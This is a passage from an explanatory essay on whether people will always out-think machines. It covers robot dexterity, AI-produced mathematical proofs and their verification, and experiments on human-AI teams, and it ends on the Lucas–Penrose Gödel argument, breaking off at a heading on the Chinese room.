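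Touch is central to Brooks's argument in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). He accepts that learning from huge datasets transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, but he says that in all three cases engineers first put the data into a form that preserved what mattered. Speech recognition, for example, relies on methods that telephone companies developed to compress a voice while keeping it intelligible. People had spent a long time learning to record and transmit sounds, pictures and words, but nobody has developed a comparable way to record, transmit and replay touch.

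To show how much touch matters, Brooks describes an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and needed four times as long. The smooth skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks concludes that companies such as Tesla and Figure, which planned to train humanoids on videos of people doing chores, were collecting the wrong data. He expects more than ten years to pass before anyone profitably deploys a humanoid with even minimal dexterity.

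Three months later, Physical Intelligence published its results on Holson's challenges, which Brooks had cited as examples of what robots could not do. Its robot completed most of them with cameras alone. Holson told Scientific American that the model estimates force from how the rubber on the fingers and the object deform.

This is good evidence that some tasks need less touch sensing than Brooks and Holson believed. The match experiment is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the woman had learned to light matches with feeling in her fingertips and then suddenly lost it, whereas a robot can learn without touch from the start. A reader of Brooks's essay mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity was very different from other people's, and that she could not have done many factory jobs.

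Physical Intelligence did not refute Brooks's whole argument, however. Its robots learned from people who guided them remotely, so their training data included recordings of the robots' own movements as well as video. Figure's home trials challenge Brooks more directly, because prior training on human behaviour made a large difference there. But the chores require little fine work with the fingertips.

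Cameras are also limited to what they can see. Brooks's example is reaching into a bag and finding the right object by feel. A sock half under the sofa poses a similar problem, and Holson says nobody yet knows how robots will handle such cases. Researchers are still working out how much vision can do. In *NoContactNoWorries*, Patil, Das and colleagues (2026) investigate whether a robot can use vision and its own posture to tell if it is touching something, which is a simpler question than how hard it is pressing. In *Beyond Implicit Force*, Wong, Liu and Dayoub (2026) start from the observation that cameras and joint positions often give only weak information about contact.

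### No proof checker for a clean carpet

After the robot closes its gripper and lifts, it has to find out whether it is holding the sock. A mathematical system can check its work much more easily, because a proof checker can test automatically whether each step of a formal proof follows from the rules. The system can make thousands of attempts, discard the failures and learn from whatever passes. Narayanan suggests that the lack of such a check may be what limits AI in fields like law, where no program can instantly tell a good argument from a bad one.

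A robot doing housework has to check its work with its own sensors. If it mistakes a fold in the carpet for a sock, it may make the same mistake when it checks the result. The Roomba's dirt sensor is a partial exception, since it can detect that a patch is clean but not that the robot missed the patch under a sock.

A checker also makes a low success rate tolerable. If one attempted proof in a thousand is correct, the checker will pick it out, and the other 999 use up only computing time. A robot that manages to pick up a sock once in a thousand attempts is useless, even if it can detect which attempt succeeded.

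Robots are also slow to practice. A program can play many games of chess at once, far faster than people could, but a robot has to move a real arm, and someone has to put the sock back after each attempt. At one attempt a minute, day and night, a single robot would need almost two years to make a million attempts. More robots would shorten that time, but they cost money and break down.

Simulation avoids some of this. In 1991 Moravec predicted that robots would eventually rehearse cooking a beef Stroganoff in software, learning from each simulated collision between elbow and cabinet before they cooked a real one. Engineers now routinely train robots in simulation, and Goldberg says it works well for walking, flying and even backflips. It is much less reliable for handling objects, because friction and tiny changes of shape are difficult to measure and model. A soft sock on a soft carpet,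 for example, involves a lot of friction and bending. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

The same problems make it hard for robots to recover when something goes wrong. When a sock starts to slip, a person tightens their grip without thinking. A robot that has learned mostly from successful demonstrations has few examples of what to do next. Brooks believes the usual training method contributes to this, because it links what the sensors detect at each moment directly to an action. People seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, and he thinks robots will have to learn to do both.

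### Rare events

Even a robot that can handle an ordinary sock will eventually encounter something unexpected on the carpet. In Brooks's 2018 example, a Roomba runs over dog mess with its brushes spinning and probably carries on cleaning, whereas a person would stop at once. Few robots have training data for such an event, and a laboratory test with clean socks would not reveal the problem.

Rare failures matter more to a manufacturer than to any one owner. If a robot does something disastrous once in 10,000 runs, an owner who runs it once a day would see a disaster about once every 27 years. A company with a million of these robots, each run once a day, would have about 100 disasters a day.

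This is one reason a working demonstration can come many years before a product. Holson points out that Waymo's self-driving cars were on the road in 2009, but he could not buy a ride until 2024. Waymo still has people who help its cars remotely in unfamiliar situations. An AI system that works on mathematics can also encounter unfamiliar problems, but its failures don't leave a physical mess to clean up.

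### Does thinking depend on bodily skill?

None of these obstacles is a lack of intelligence in the ordinary sense. But some researchers believe that intelligence depends on physical skill. If they are right, a robot's trouble handling a sock suggests that machine thinking may be limited too. That trouble is very little evidence of such a limit if abstract thinking can develop separately.

Brooks defended the first view, known as embodied intelligence, in his 1990 paper *Elephants Don't Play Chess*. Elephants are intelligent even though they have no talent for the abstract games that AI researchers admired. In his 2018 essay he argued that machines would not understand the world as we do until they had something like the hundred or so perceptual tricks that evolution gave us. One of his main examples, a robot that cares for an elderly person at home, would certainly need those tricks, but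 it is less clear that a program working on algebra would.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, makes the best-known version of the argument today. In July 2026, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he said that there were no domestic robots and that no machine could do what a house cat can. He compared robots unfavourably with rats in a BBC interview summarised in tportal's *ChatGPT, Claude i Gemini nisu budućnost AI-a u robotima*. He believes language models don't understand the physical world, and he has founded AMI Labs to build "world models" instead. He defines a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action (quoted in Brown University, 2026). Such a model might predict whether pulling the sock will also drag the rug.

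LeCun thinks machines may one day equal people. He told an audience in June that his approach might lead "perhaps all the way to human intelligence", and that improving language models was "kind of a slow way" to get there, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). His comparisons with animals are good evidence that machines lack physical understanding. To show that this also limits abstract thinking, he would have to show that abstract thinking depends on the kind of physical understanding a cat has. Human reasoning did evolve from animal abilities, but there may be other ways to produce it.

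Moravec believed that human reasoning rests on older skills, but he expected engineers to develop machine reasoning separately and combine it with capable robots in the 2030s. By then, he thought, the reasoning programs would be "quite superhuman". He considered the lack of common sense a serious weakness in the programs of 1991. For example, a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. Today's language models don't make that mistake, even though they have no physical experience of bicycles or infections.

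Brooks concedes much of this point. In his 2025 essay he writes that language models became proficient without the grounding in real-world experience "that everyone had expected" them to need. A weaker form of the embodied view can survive, because the models learned from text written by people with bodies. Narayanan likewise suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a system can learn without all the knowledge beneath it. But if machines can get enough of that knowledge from text, they do not need to master physical tasks such as housework before they can reason abstractly.

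Experiments with robots suggest that the two abilities overlap but are not the same. Holson says that a robot model benefits from earlier training on text and images, because it starts out with some idea of what a teapot is. Yet Physical Intelligence's standard vision-language model, which had plenty of this training, could not complete a single chore. General knowledge helps a robot choose what to do, but the robot still needs physical data to learn how to do it.

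The embodied view is most convincing for intellectual work that relies on physical knowledge nobody has written down. An engineer may know from experience that a spanner won't reach a certain part, and a chemist may notice that a mixture looks wrong. A machine that cannot handle a sock may well lack such knowledge. Its failure is much weaker evidence that it would struggle with mathematics or programming, where people have recorded far more of what they know and a computer can check much of the work.

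## At which kinds of thinking have machines overtaken people?

Machines now beat the best people at board games and in some programming contests, and in 2026 they began to solve mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. People are probably still better at months-long work with no clear test of success, and at deciding which problems are worth working on. People working with a machine usually do better than they would alone, but often worse than the machine alone.

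### Games and contests

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. Each program could play only its own game, and both games have fixed rules and a definite winner, so these victories were weak evidence about thinking in general.

Results from programming and mathematics contests are harder to dismiss, because contestants have not seen the problems before. At the 2025 ICPC, the top programming contest for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, The Decoder reported. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their systems had earned full marks on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, according to AFP. Seven of the 666 human contestants, all school students, also earned full marks, so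 the systems only tied with the best contestants.

The people who set a contest problem already know a solution, and a strong student can find one in a few hours. A research problem may have no solution that anyone can find.

### Points in a plane

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*, because most points have four neighbours and each pair uses two points.

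Erdős found a better way to use the grid. If the points are one unit apart, a point well inside the grid has 12 others at a distance of 5. Four of them lie along its row and column, and the other eight are 3 steps away in one direction and 4 in the other. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns all those distances into 1, which gives nearly 6*n* pairs. Some other distances separate each point from even more points, and the best choice gives about *n*<sup>1 + C/log log n</sup> pairs, where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that this must happen for any arrangement of points, and most experts believed him.

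In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had proved them wrong. For infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangements have at least *n*<sup>1 + δ</sup> pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The guaranteed gain over Erdős's grid appears only with astronomically many points, but the conjecture was about what happens as *n* grows without limit.

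The grid is the simplest of many number systems with a similar structure, and the model's construction uses more complicated ones. In these, each number has many coordinates, and each coordinate is a point in a plane. The model found systems with a huge number of steps that have a length of exactly 1 in every coordinate. Keeping only one coordinate of each number gives a set of points in an ordinary plane, and all those steps are still one unit long.

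Specialists in number theory already knew that suitable systems existed. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why nobody had used them for this. Sawin explains that the natural approach is to pick one richer system and take more and more points from it. This gives exactly Erdős's old result whichever system one picks, so there seems to be no reason to try others. The model instead limited the size of the coordinates and let their number grow. Jacob Tsimerman had thought of doing this when he briefly looked for a counterexample, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails.

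The people who ran the model contributed very little to the discovery. Williams writes in *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails* that OpenAI's researchers gave the model the conjecture and left it to work alone. Daniel Litt, a specialist in the relevant number theory, checked the proof at OpenAI's request. He and eight other mathematicians then published a shorter version they had verified themselves. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal.

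Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, was more cautious. She believes the same experts would have found the counterexample if somebody had asked them to look for one and they had spent about as long searching as they spent studying the model's proof. She also points out that one success does not show how often AI systems have claimed a proof that was wrong.

### An operator with no invariant subspace

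The second example concerns operators, which are rules that move every point of a space while preserving addition and scaling. Suppose an operator stretches a flat sheet to twice its width. Points on the horizontal line through the centre move but stay on that line, so the line is an invariant subspace. The Conversation's *Has a mathematician solved the 'invariant subspace problem'?* describes such lines as directions that the operator only stretches or flips.

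In a space with complex coordinates and a finite number of dimensions, at least two, every operator has an invariant subspace other than the centre point and the whole space. Mathematicians had wondered since the 1930s whether the same is true in a Hilbert space with infinitely many dimensions, where lengths and angles still make sense. There, the subspace must also be closed, meaning it contains every point that its own points get arbitrarily close to. A proof would have to cover every operator that stretches distances by no more than some fixed factor, but a single operator without such a subspace would show that the answer is no.

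On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper, with its model Claude as the only author, that describes an operator with no invariant subspaces. According to Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, Claude started with operators on finite-dimensional spaces, then added more blocks and made small changes to how the blocks affect each other. The final operator is the limit of this process. Every operator along the way has invariant subspaces, but Claude proved by contradiction that the limit has none.

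Claude built on an earlier AI-generated result. The AI-generated mathematics that OpenAI released in autumn 2026 included an operator with no *hyperinvariant* subspace, which is a subspace that the operator and every operator commuting with it map into itself. This is a weaker result, because such an operator can still have ordinary invariant subspaces. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the release, notes that OpenAI's result left the ordinary problem untouched. Claude read OpenAI's result on 5 November and had its own proof by 14 November, according to CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026). It borrowed the idea of building an operator from blocks but found a different way to connect them.

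Anthropic's mathematicians read and confirmed the argument, and the company published a 3,640-line version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. As CafeF points out, a proof checker cannot establish whether the formal statement expresses the famous problem or an easier one. A person has to read the statement to find out. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) traced every definition and found that the statement matches the problem. The auditors also ran the proof through three separate checkers, which all accepted it. When they deleted the condition that the subspace must be closed, Lean rejected the proof, as it should, because the claim is false without that condition.

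Using several checkers guards against bugs in any one of them. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean, present up to version 4.33.1, that made it accept a bogus proof. The audit of Claude's operator used version 4.34.1, which includes the fix.

### From counterexamples to proofs

Both results are counterexamples, and some mathematicians thought this mattered. Gowers recalls mishearing the news about the unit distance problem and thinking that the model had proved Erdős right. He spent the evening wondering whether it would soon be "all over for mathematicians". He was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky.

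Gowers suggests making this distinction precise by measuring a proof's difficulty as roughly the length of the shortest list of hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. He guesses that the list for the unit distance problem is fairly short: look for a counterexample, generalise the grid, and let the number system grow. Perhaps people still have an advantage in finding proofs that need a much longer list, but he sees no clear reason why it would last even two years. He bets that AI will soon solve problems that nobody can dismiss as easier than expected.

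The next famous result was another counterexample, this time to the Jacobian conjecture, a question in algebra from 1939. Anthropic's model Fable found it in July, and mathematicians had verified it by the following morning, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. In Xataka's *¿De verdad necesitamos tantos matemáticos?*, Chris Bowman-Scargill of the University of York made much the same distinction as Gowers. He said that overturning a conjecture is very different from building whole branches of mathematics, which still required human creativity.

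Four months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and an internal version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Members of the Lean community certified it within a day, according to *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026). The proof shows that AI can do more than find counterexamples, whether or not the physicist Roger Penrose is right that human mathematical insight is beyond any computer.

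The machines' methods also don't always look like ones a person would have chosen. Amnon Shashua, a computer scientist who runs an AI company, was most impressed by Claude's 70-page proof of Valiant's conjecture, a problem from 1979 about the limits of computation. In Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence*, he said that a human mathematician would never have thought of using the tools Claude chose, and compared them to the "alien" moves by DeepMind's programs that had startled Go players.

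Part of Bowman-Scargill's point still holds after the Riemann proof, because nobody fully understands the proof yet. Until mathematicians do, they cannot tell how much new theory it contains that they could use elsewhere. Eugenia Cheng goes further and denies that it is mathematics at all. In a comment quoted in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, she compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which is a triumph of engineering but isn't mountaineering. This is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but the proof is still evidence against the claim that machines cannot solve the hardest problems.

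A study by Neil Thompson and colleagues at MIT is a better guide than famous successes to how AI does on a typical research problem. The researchers took problems from theoretical papers published between December 2025 and May 2026, in fields such as statistics, economics and quantum physics. They blocked the models' internet access and chose papers too recent for the models to have learned the answers in training. La Nación's *Crece la capacidad de la IA para resolver problemas científicos* reports that the best models went from solving about 2% of the problems in mid-2024 to about 35% in mid-2026. The strongest model in the study, GPT-5.5, failed on almost two thirds of them, though OpenAI has since released more capable models.

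### Software and long projects

The strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. One of the largest documented examples is a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and in 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a multi-year project to translate it into Lean. Anthropic reports that in August 2026 Claude wrote a complete version in 11 days, working largely on its own. Claude's version contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, including roughly 2.5 million lines of automatically generated boilerplate.

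No person could write that much code in 11 days, and a program of this size fails if its parts do not fit together. But Claude was following a proof that people had already found, and it could use Lean to check whether each piece was correct. Most large software projects have no guide or test this good, because customers change their minds and a program can pass all its tests and still be useless.

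### Where people still lead

People get better at a job by doing it. A new shop assistant who is told to stop giving so many discounts will usually remember. In spring 2025, Anthropic had a Claude agent run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who were almost its only customers. When one employee questioned the discount, the agent agreed and cancelled it, but forgot the decision within days, according to Babel's *Розробник AI доручив автономному агенту Клавдію торгувати напоями в офісі*.

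That experiment is more than a year and a half old, and newer systems handle memory much better. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes software that coordinates many AI agents on a single problem and stores their partial results, objections and failed attempts for the next round. Claude's work on the invariant subspace problem also shows that a model can learn from a new document and soon use what it learned. But keeping good notes isn't quite the same as becoming skilled. None of these projects tested whether a machine can pick up the unwritten knowledge of an experienced nurse or mechanic over months in one workplace. People probably still have an advantage here, but the shop is weak evidence of how large that advantage is today.

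The case for a human lead in long, unsupervised projects has also narrowed. The 11-day Fermat project shows that AI systems can keep track of some tasks that last for days. The shop differed from the Fermat project mainly in its feedback. A bad price produces no error message, so the agent could go on losing money without noticing. The human lead is therefore likely to be greatest where mistakes take weeks to show and the goal is partly a matter of judgement, as in running a business or a laboratory.

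Choosing worthwhile questions is the human advantage people mention most often. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that "people choose the problems that matter", and the record so far fits this. Erdős posed the unit distance problem, and OpenAI's staff put it on the list they gave the model. Alpöge asked Fable to refute the Jacobian conjecture when other mathematicians were trying to prove it. Litt observes that people pick a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand them deeply, whereas the best autonomous AI results have come from working through lists of problems and solving some of them.

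This is good evidence about how people have used the models, but weaker evidence about what the models can do. People who always give a model its problems cannot learn whether it can choose good ones. Within the unit distance problem, the model did choose a good direction. Arul Shankar, who read its recorded reasoning, notes that it spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, although nearly all the experts believed the conjecture. Gowers expects AI to soon become good at asking interesting questions and building theories. Nobody has yet settled the matter with a direct test, in which experts would judge research questions without knowing whether a person or a machine had proposed them, then wait to see which proved fruitful.

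### What became of chess teams

If machines overtake unaided people at more and more kinds of thinking, anyone who claims that humans will always out-think them has to count people who use machines. Prescott argued this way in 2015, predicting that a person with a loyal AI would beat either one alone, and gave chess as his example.

Chess once fit his description. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov helped start a form of the game in which each player could consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines. They defeated grandmasters who also had computers, because they were better at deciding which program to consult and when to look further into a position.

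Human-computer chess teams had an advantage only while the programs had weaknesses that a person could spot. As engines improved, those weaknesses became rarer and harder to recognise. Someone who overrules a leading engine today is far more likely to spoil a good move than to correct a bad one, so people have lost most of the useful role they kept for some years after machines overtook them at chess. Teams survive in correspondence chess, where players may use engines and think for days, but games between the top players nearly always end in a draw.

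### Experiments on human-machine teams

Researchers have tested teams of people and AI on many tasks besides chess. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. To compare results across such different tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a slight correction for small samples.

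The human-machine teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the person or the machine alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, the average team scored at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's results.

These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) analyzed experiments with generative AI, which produces text or images. Their analysis covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, nearly all of which were absent from the earlier analysis. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever partner did better alone (*g* = −0.35).

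Only 171 of the comparisons included the AI working alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the human researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. But the two analyses used different methods and almost entirely different studies, so their shared result is probably not an accident. Both also found that results varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor predictor of how any particular team will perform.

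### When a person helps

The 2024 analysis found that much of this variation depends on whether people or the AI perform better alone. When people did better, combining the two gave better results than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI did better, adding a person gave worse results than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

One set of experiments shows how this happens. The researchers kept the screen layout, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same across different tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds.

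| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | With perfect deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | about 88% |
| Pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | about 95% |

The figures in the last column are calculated rather than measured. The calculation assumes that people and the AI make mistakes independently, and that the team always follows whichever is right. Both would then be wrong on 0.27 × 0.45, or about 12%, of the hotel reviews, and the team would get the other 88% right. Both would be wrong on about 5% of the birds.

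Both teams therefore had room to beat the AI, but only the bird team did. A review is either real or fake, so overruling the AI improves the result only if the person is right in more than half of the cases where they disagree. People who spot fake reviews at little better than chance are unlikely to know when the AI is wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

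A person can add something to a stronger AI in two ways. The first is by having information the AI lacks. For example, a doctor who has examined a patient may know something that does not appear in the scan, which is useful even if the AI reads scans better than any doctor. The second is by having different weaknesses from the AI and recognising them. A person makes the result worse by overruling good advice or by accepting bad advice without checking it.

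How people and AI divide the work also matters. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its advice and a person made the final decision, so both were doing the same job. The 2026 analysis found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. That comparison was exploratory, and teams that divide their work may differ in other ways.

The Riemann proof is a case of such a division. Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of the subject. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*. Nobody has reported how Claude would have done without him, so we can't tell whether the two did better together than Claude would have alone. The work on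 the unit distance problem was divided differently. The model found the counterexample alone, and people afterwards simplified the proof and improved the result.

This evidence supports Prescott's claim that people can use AI to improve themselves, and that they do. But in the experiments so far, teams of people and AI have not, on average, beaten the AI alone. Prescott could reply that a team need never do worse than its AI, because the person can defer whenever the AI is better. That is correct in principle, although the hotel experiment shows how hard it is in practice. But a person who defers to the AI is not out-thinking it, and as AI improves, deferring will be the best choice on more tasks.

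### Humanity as a whole

Another reply is that it is a mistake to compare a machine with one person, or with one person and an assistant. A February 2026 essay in The Conversation argues that human intelligence is collective. Scientists depend on shared language, methods others developed and institutions such as peer review, and groups can outperform even their best members if they communicate well and have different perspectives. According to the essay, AI systems "do not cooperate" and process information in isolation.

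No individual could rebuild modern mathematics from scratch, so a machine that can out-think any one person might still fall far short of what millions of people achieve together over centuries.

AI systems can work together, contrary to the claim that they work in isolation. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours (Awan, 2026, *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*). The agents in *Stellar Colosseum* worked on the unit distance problem using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access. Over 15 rounds of exchanging results and objections, they arrived at the central idea of OpenAI's solution. AI systems can also build on work from rival companies, as Claude did when it took an idea from OpenAI's operator. The essay adds that AI systems do not "negotiate meaning"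 or form social bonds, but whether these agents do so does not affect whether they solve the problem.

The essay's own argument helps to identify a weakness in teams of AI agents. Groups benefit from different perspectives, but 10,000 copies of one model have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots. A thousand mathematicians from different countries and specialities are likely to make more varied mistakes, so they have more chances to correct each other. Developers can reduce the problem by mixing models or giving the agents different roles, but it is unclear how far this can replace the variety among people.

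The unit distance problem allows a rare, almost direct comparison between a machine and humanity. Noga Alon, a leading figure in combinatorial geometry, believes that every mathematician in the field had thought about the problem, yet none of them solved it in 80 years. The necessary number theory was already in print. If Wood is right that a suitable group of experts could have found the counterexample, humanity had the knowledge but had never brought the right people together to look for one. A model trained on the literature of both fields found it by trying an approach that most experts considered hopeless.

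The model also relied on that printed mathematics, all of which people had written. In that sense, humanity's collective intelligence deserves part of the credit for the model's success, and for anything later systems build on it. But if we count everything AI achieves with human knowledge as a human achievement, no result could ever show that machines had overtaken humanity.

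## Is there a proof that no machine can equal a human mind?

No one has proved that a machine cannot equal a human mind. Philosophers and scientists have offered several arguments for this claim since 1961, but each depends on a premise that nobody has established. Some of the arguments concern what a machine could understand or feel, so even if correct, they would not limit what machines can do.

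Mark Bishop, a computer scientist at Goldsmiths, University of London, combined three of these arguments in a reply to Hawking's warning, *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence* (2014). He argued that computers lack understanding, consciousness and mathematical insight, so some parts of human mentality will always be beyond them. He called this difference a "humanity gap", as quoted in The Independent's *Stephen Hawking right about dangers of AI... but for the wrong reasons*. A longer version, *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, concludes that a human mind working with an AI will always be more powerful than the AI alone. Prescott made the same prediction, but experiments on human-machine teams have not supported it on average.

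Bishop thought Hawking was also partly right. Machines without these faculties could still threaten humanity, for example as autonomous weapons that react to each other and turn a small incident into a war. So even a sound proof that machines cannot equal human minds would not show that machines are safe.

### Gödel's theorem

Bishop took his argument about mathematical insight from Roger Penrose's 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind*. The philosopher J. R. Lucas had published an earlier version in 1961. Both arguments rely on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

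A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof so precise that a computer could check every step. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic leaves some true statements about whole numbers unproved. He did this by showing how to construct one for any system F of this kind.

1. Give every formula and every proof in F its own code number, much as a computer stores text as numbers.
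2. Checking a proof is a mechanical task, so "*x* is the code number of a proof of formula number *y*" can be written as a statement of arithmetic about *x* and *y*.
3. Write a formula, G, which states that no number *x* is the code number of a proof of G itself. In effect, G means "F cannot prove this sentence".

Suppose F could prove G. That proof would have a code number, and F could also prove, by calculation, that the number belongs to a proof of G. F would then have proved both that G has a proof and, by proving G, that it has none, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it cannot prove G. That is what G means, so G is true.

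Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, applied Gödel's theorem to minds. A machine that follows definite rules corresponds to a formal system, and the statements it can produce as true correspond to theorems. Every consistent machine that can do arithmetic therefore has a Gödel sentence that it cannot produce as true. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true. Lucas concluded that no machine is a complete model of the mind.

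An engineer could add G to the machine's axioms, but that would create a new machine with a new unprovable sentence. Lucas showed that automating this step doesn't help either, because a machine that keeps adding such sentences forever must follow a finite rule, and a person can apply Gödel's method to the machine with that rule included.

### Turing's reply, and what Lucas conceded

Turing had considered this kind of argument in 1950. He pointed out that people often give wrong answers too, and that a person who finds a question one machine can't answer correctly has beaten only that machine, because another machine could answer it.

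Lucas replied that he did not need to beat all machines at once. Anyone who believes the mind is a machine has to say which machine, and Lucas could then find the sentence that this machine cannot prove. He was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior. He admitted the question the machine cannot answer is "niggling", and expected machines to outdo people in many other respects.

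Given this concession, humans might not always out-think machines even if Lucas was right. A machine could surpass every mathematician on every problem that mathematicians care about and fail only to prove a peculiar sentence about itself, which a second machine could prove.

Near the end of his paper, Lucas also conceded that a sufficiently complicated device might stop being predictable and begin to have a mind of its own. He would then no longer call it a machine, and people would have found a second way of bringing minds into the world, besides having children. This will not comfort someone who worries about what engineers might build, because the worry is the same whether or not the result counts as a "machine".

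### Can we know that we are consistent?

Critics usually attack the step in which a person "sees" that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional statement too. Gödel used this fact to reach his second theorem, that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If it could, it could also prove G. A person has an advantage over F only if they know that F is consistent.

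Most mathematicians are confident that they know ordinary arithmetic is consistent. But Lucas's argument requires us to know this about any machine proposed as a model of the whole human mind. To know that such a machine is consistent, we would have to know that our own mathematical reasoning is consistent. Lucas himself mentions a reason for doubt. The everyday idea of a set seemed obviously sound until logicians derived a contradiction from it.

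He answered that human contradictions are mistakes, like a machine's occasional malfunctions, and that people give them up once they notice them. He also believed that we have to assume we are consistent for thought to be possible at all. That assumption may be sensible, but the argument requires us to know that we are consistent.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem does not apply. Lucas objected that an inconsistent system can prove anything, and sane people do not assert just anything. He thought a fallible machine that corrected its mistakes would still have a sentence it could not prove. He may be right, but nobody could use this point against a modern AI system. To do so, a person would need a complete description of how the system reasons, including its billions of adjustable numbers, and would then have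 to establish that all its corrected conclusions are consistent.

People also have blind spots. In *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), a reply to Lucas, the philosopher C. H. Whiteley called the argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". His best-known example is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, yet everyone else can see that it is true, and hardly anyone would conclude from this that everyone else has a better mind than Lucas.

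Philosophers still defend the argument. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) restates it and makes its assumptions explicit. This version concerns claims that every whole number passes some checkable test, such as that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It assumes an idealised human who never endorses a false claim of this type, or who is at least entitled to trust that the machine's system does not prove one. It also assumes that one fixed machine has to represent everything this person could ever work out. The mathematics is straightforward under these assumptions. But real mathematicians make mistakes and learn new methods, so a conclusion about the idealised person does not automatically apply to them.

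Penrose tried to support the conclusion with physics. He reasoned that if mathematical insight is beyond any computation, something in the brain must be too, and with the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff he proposed that quantum processes inside nerve cells are responsible. Few neuroscientists accept this. Guerzhoy (2026) observes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that Penrose leaves open that thinking is computation in some wider sense, as long as no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer, could do it. If Penrose is right, his argument applies only to digital computers, and engineers who understood the physics might still build some other device that uses it. Digital computers have also proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for generations, so this kind of research does not seem to require whatever insight they lack.

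### The Chinese room

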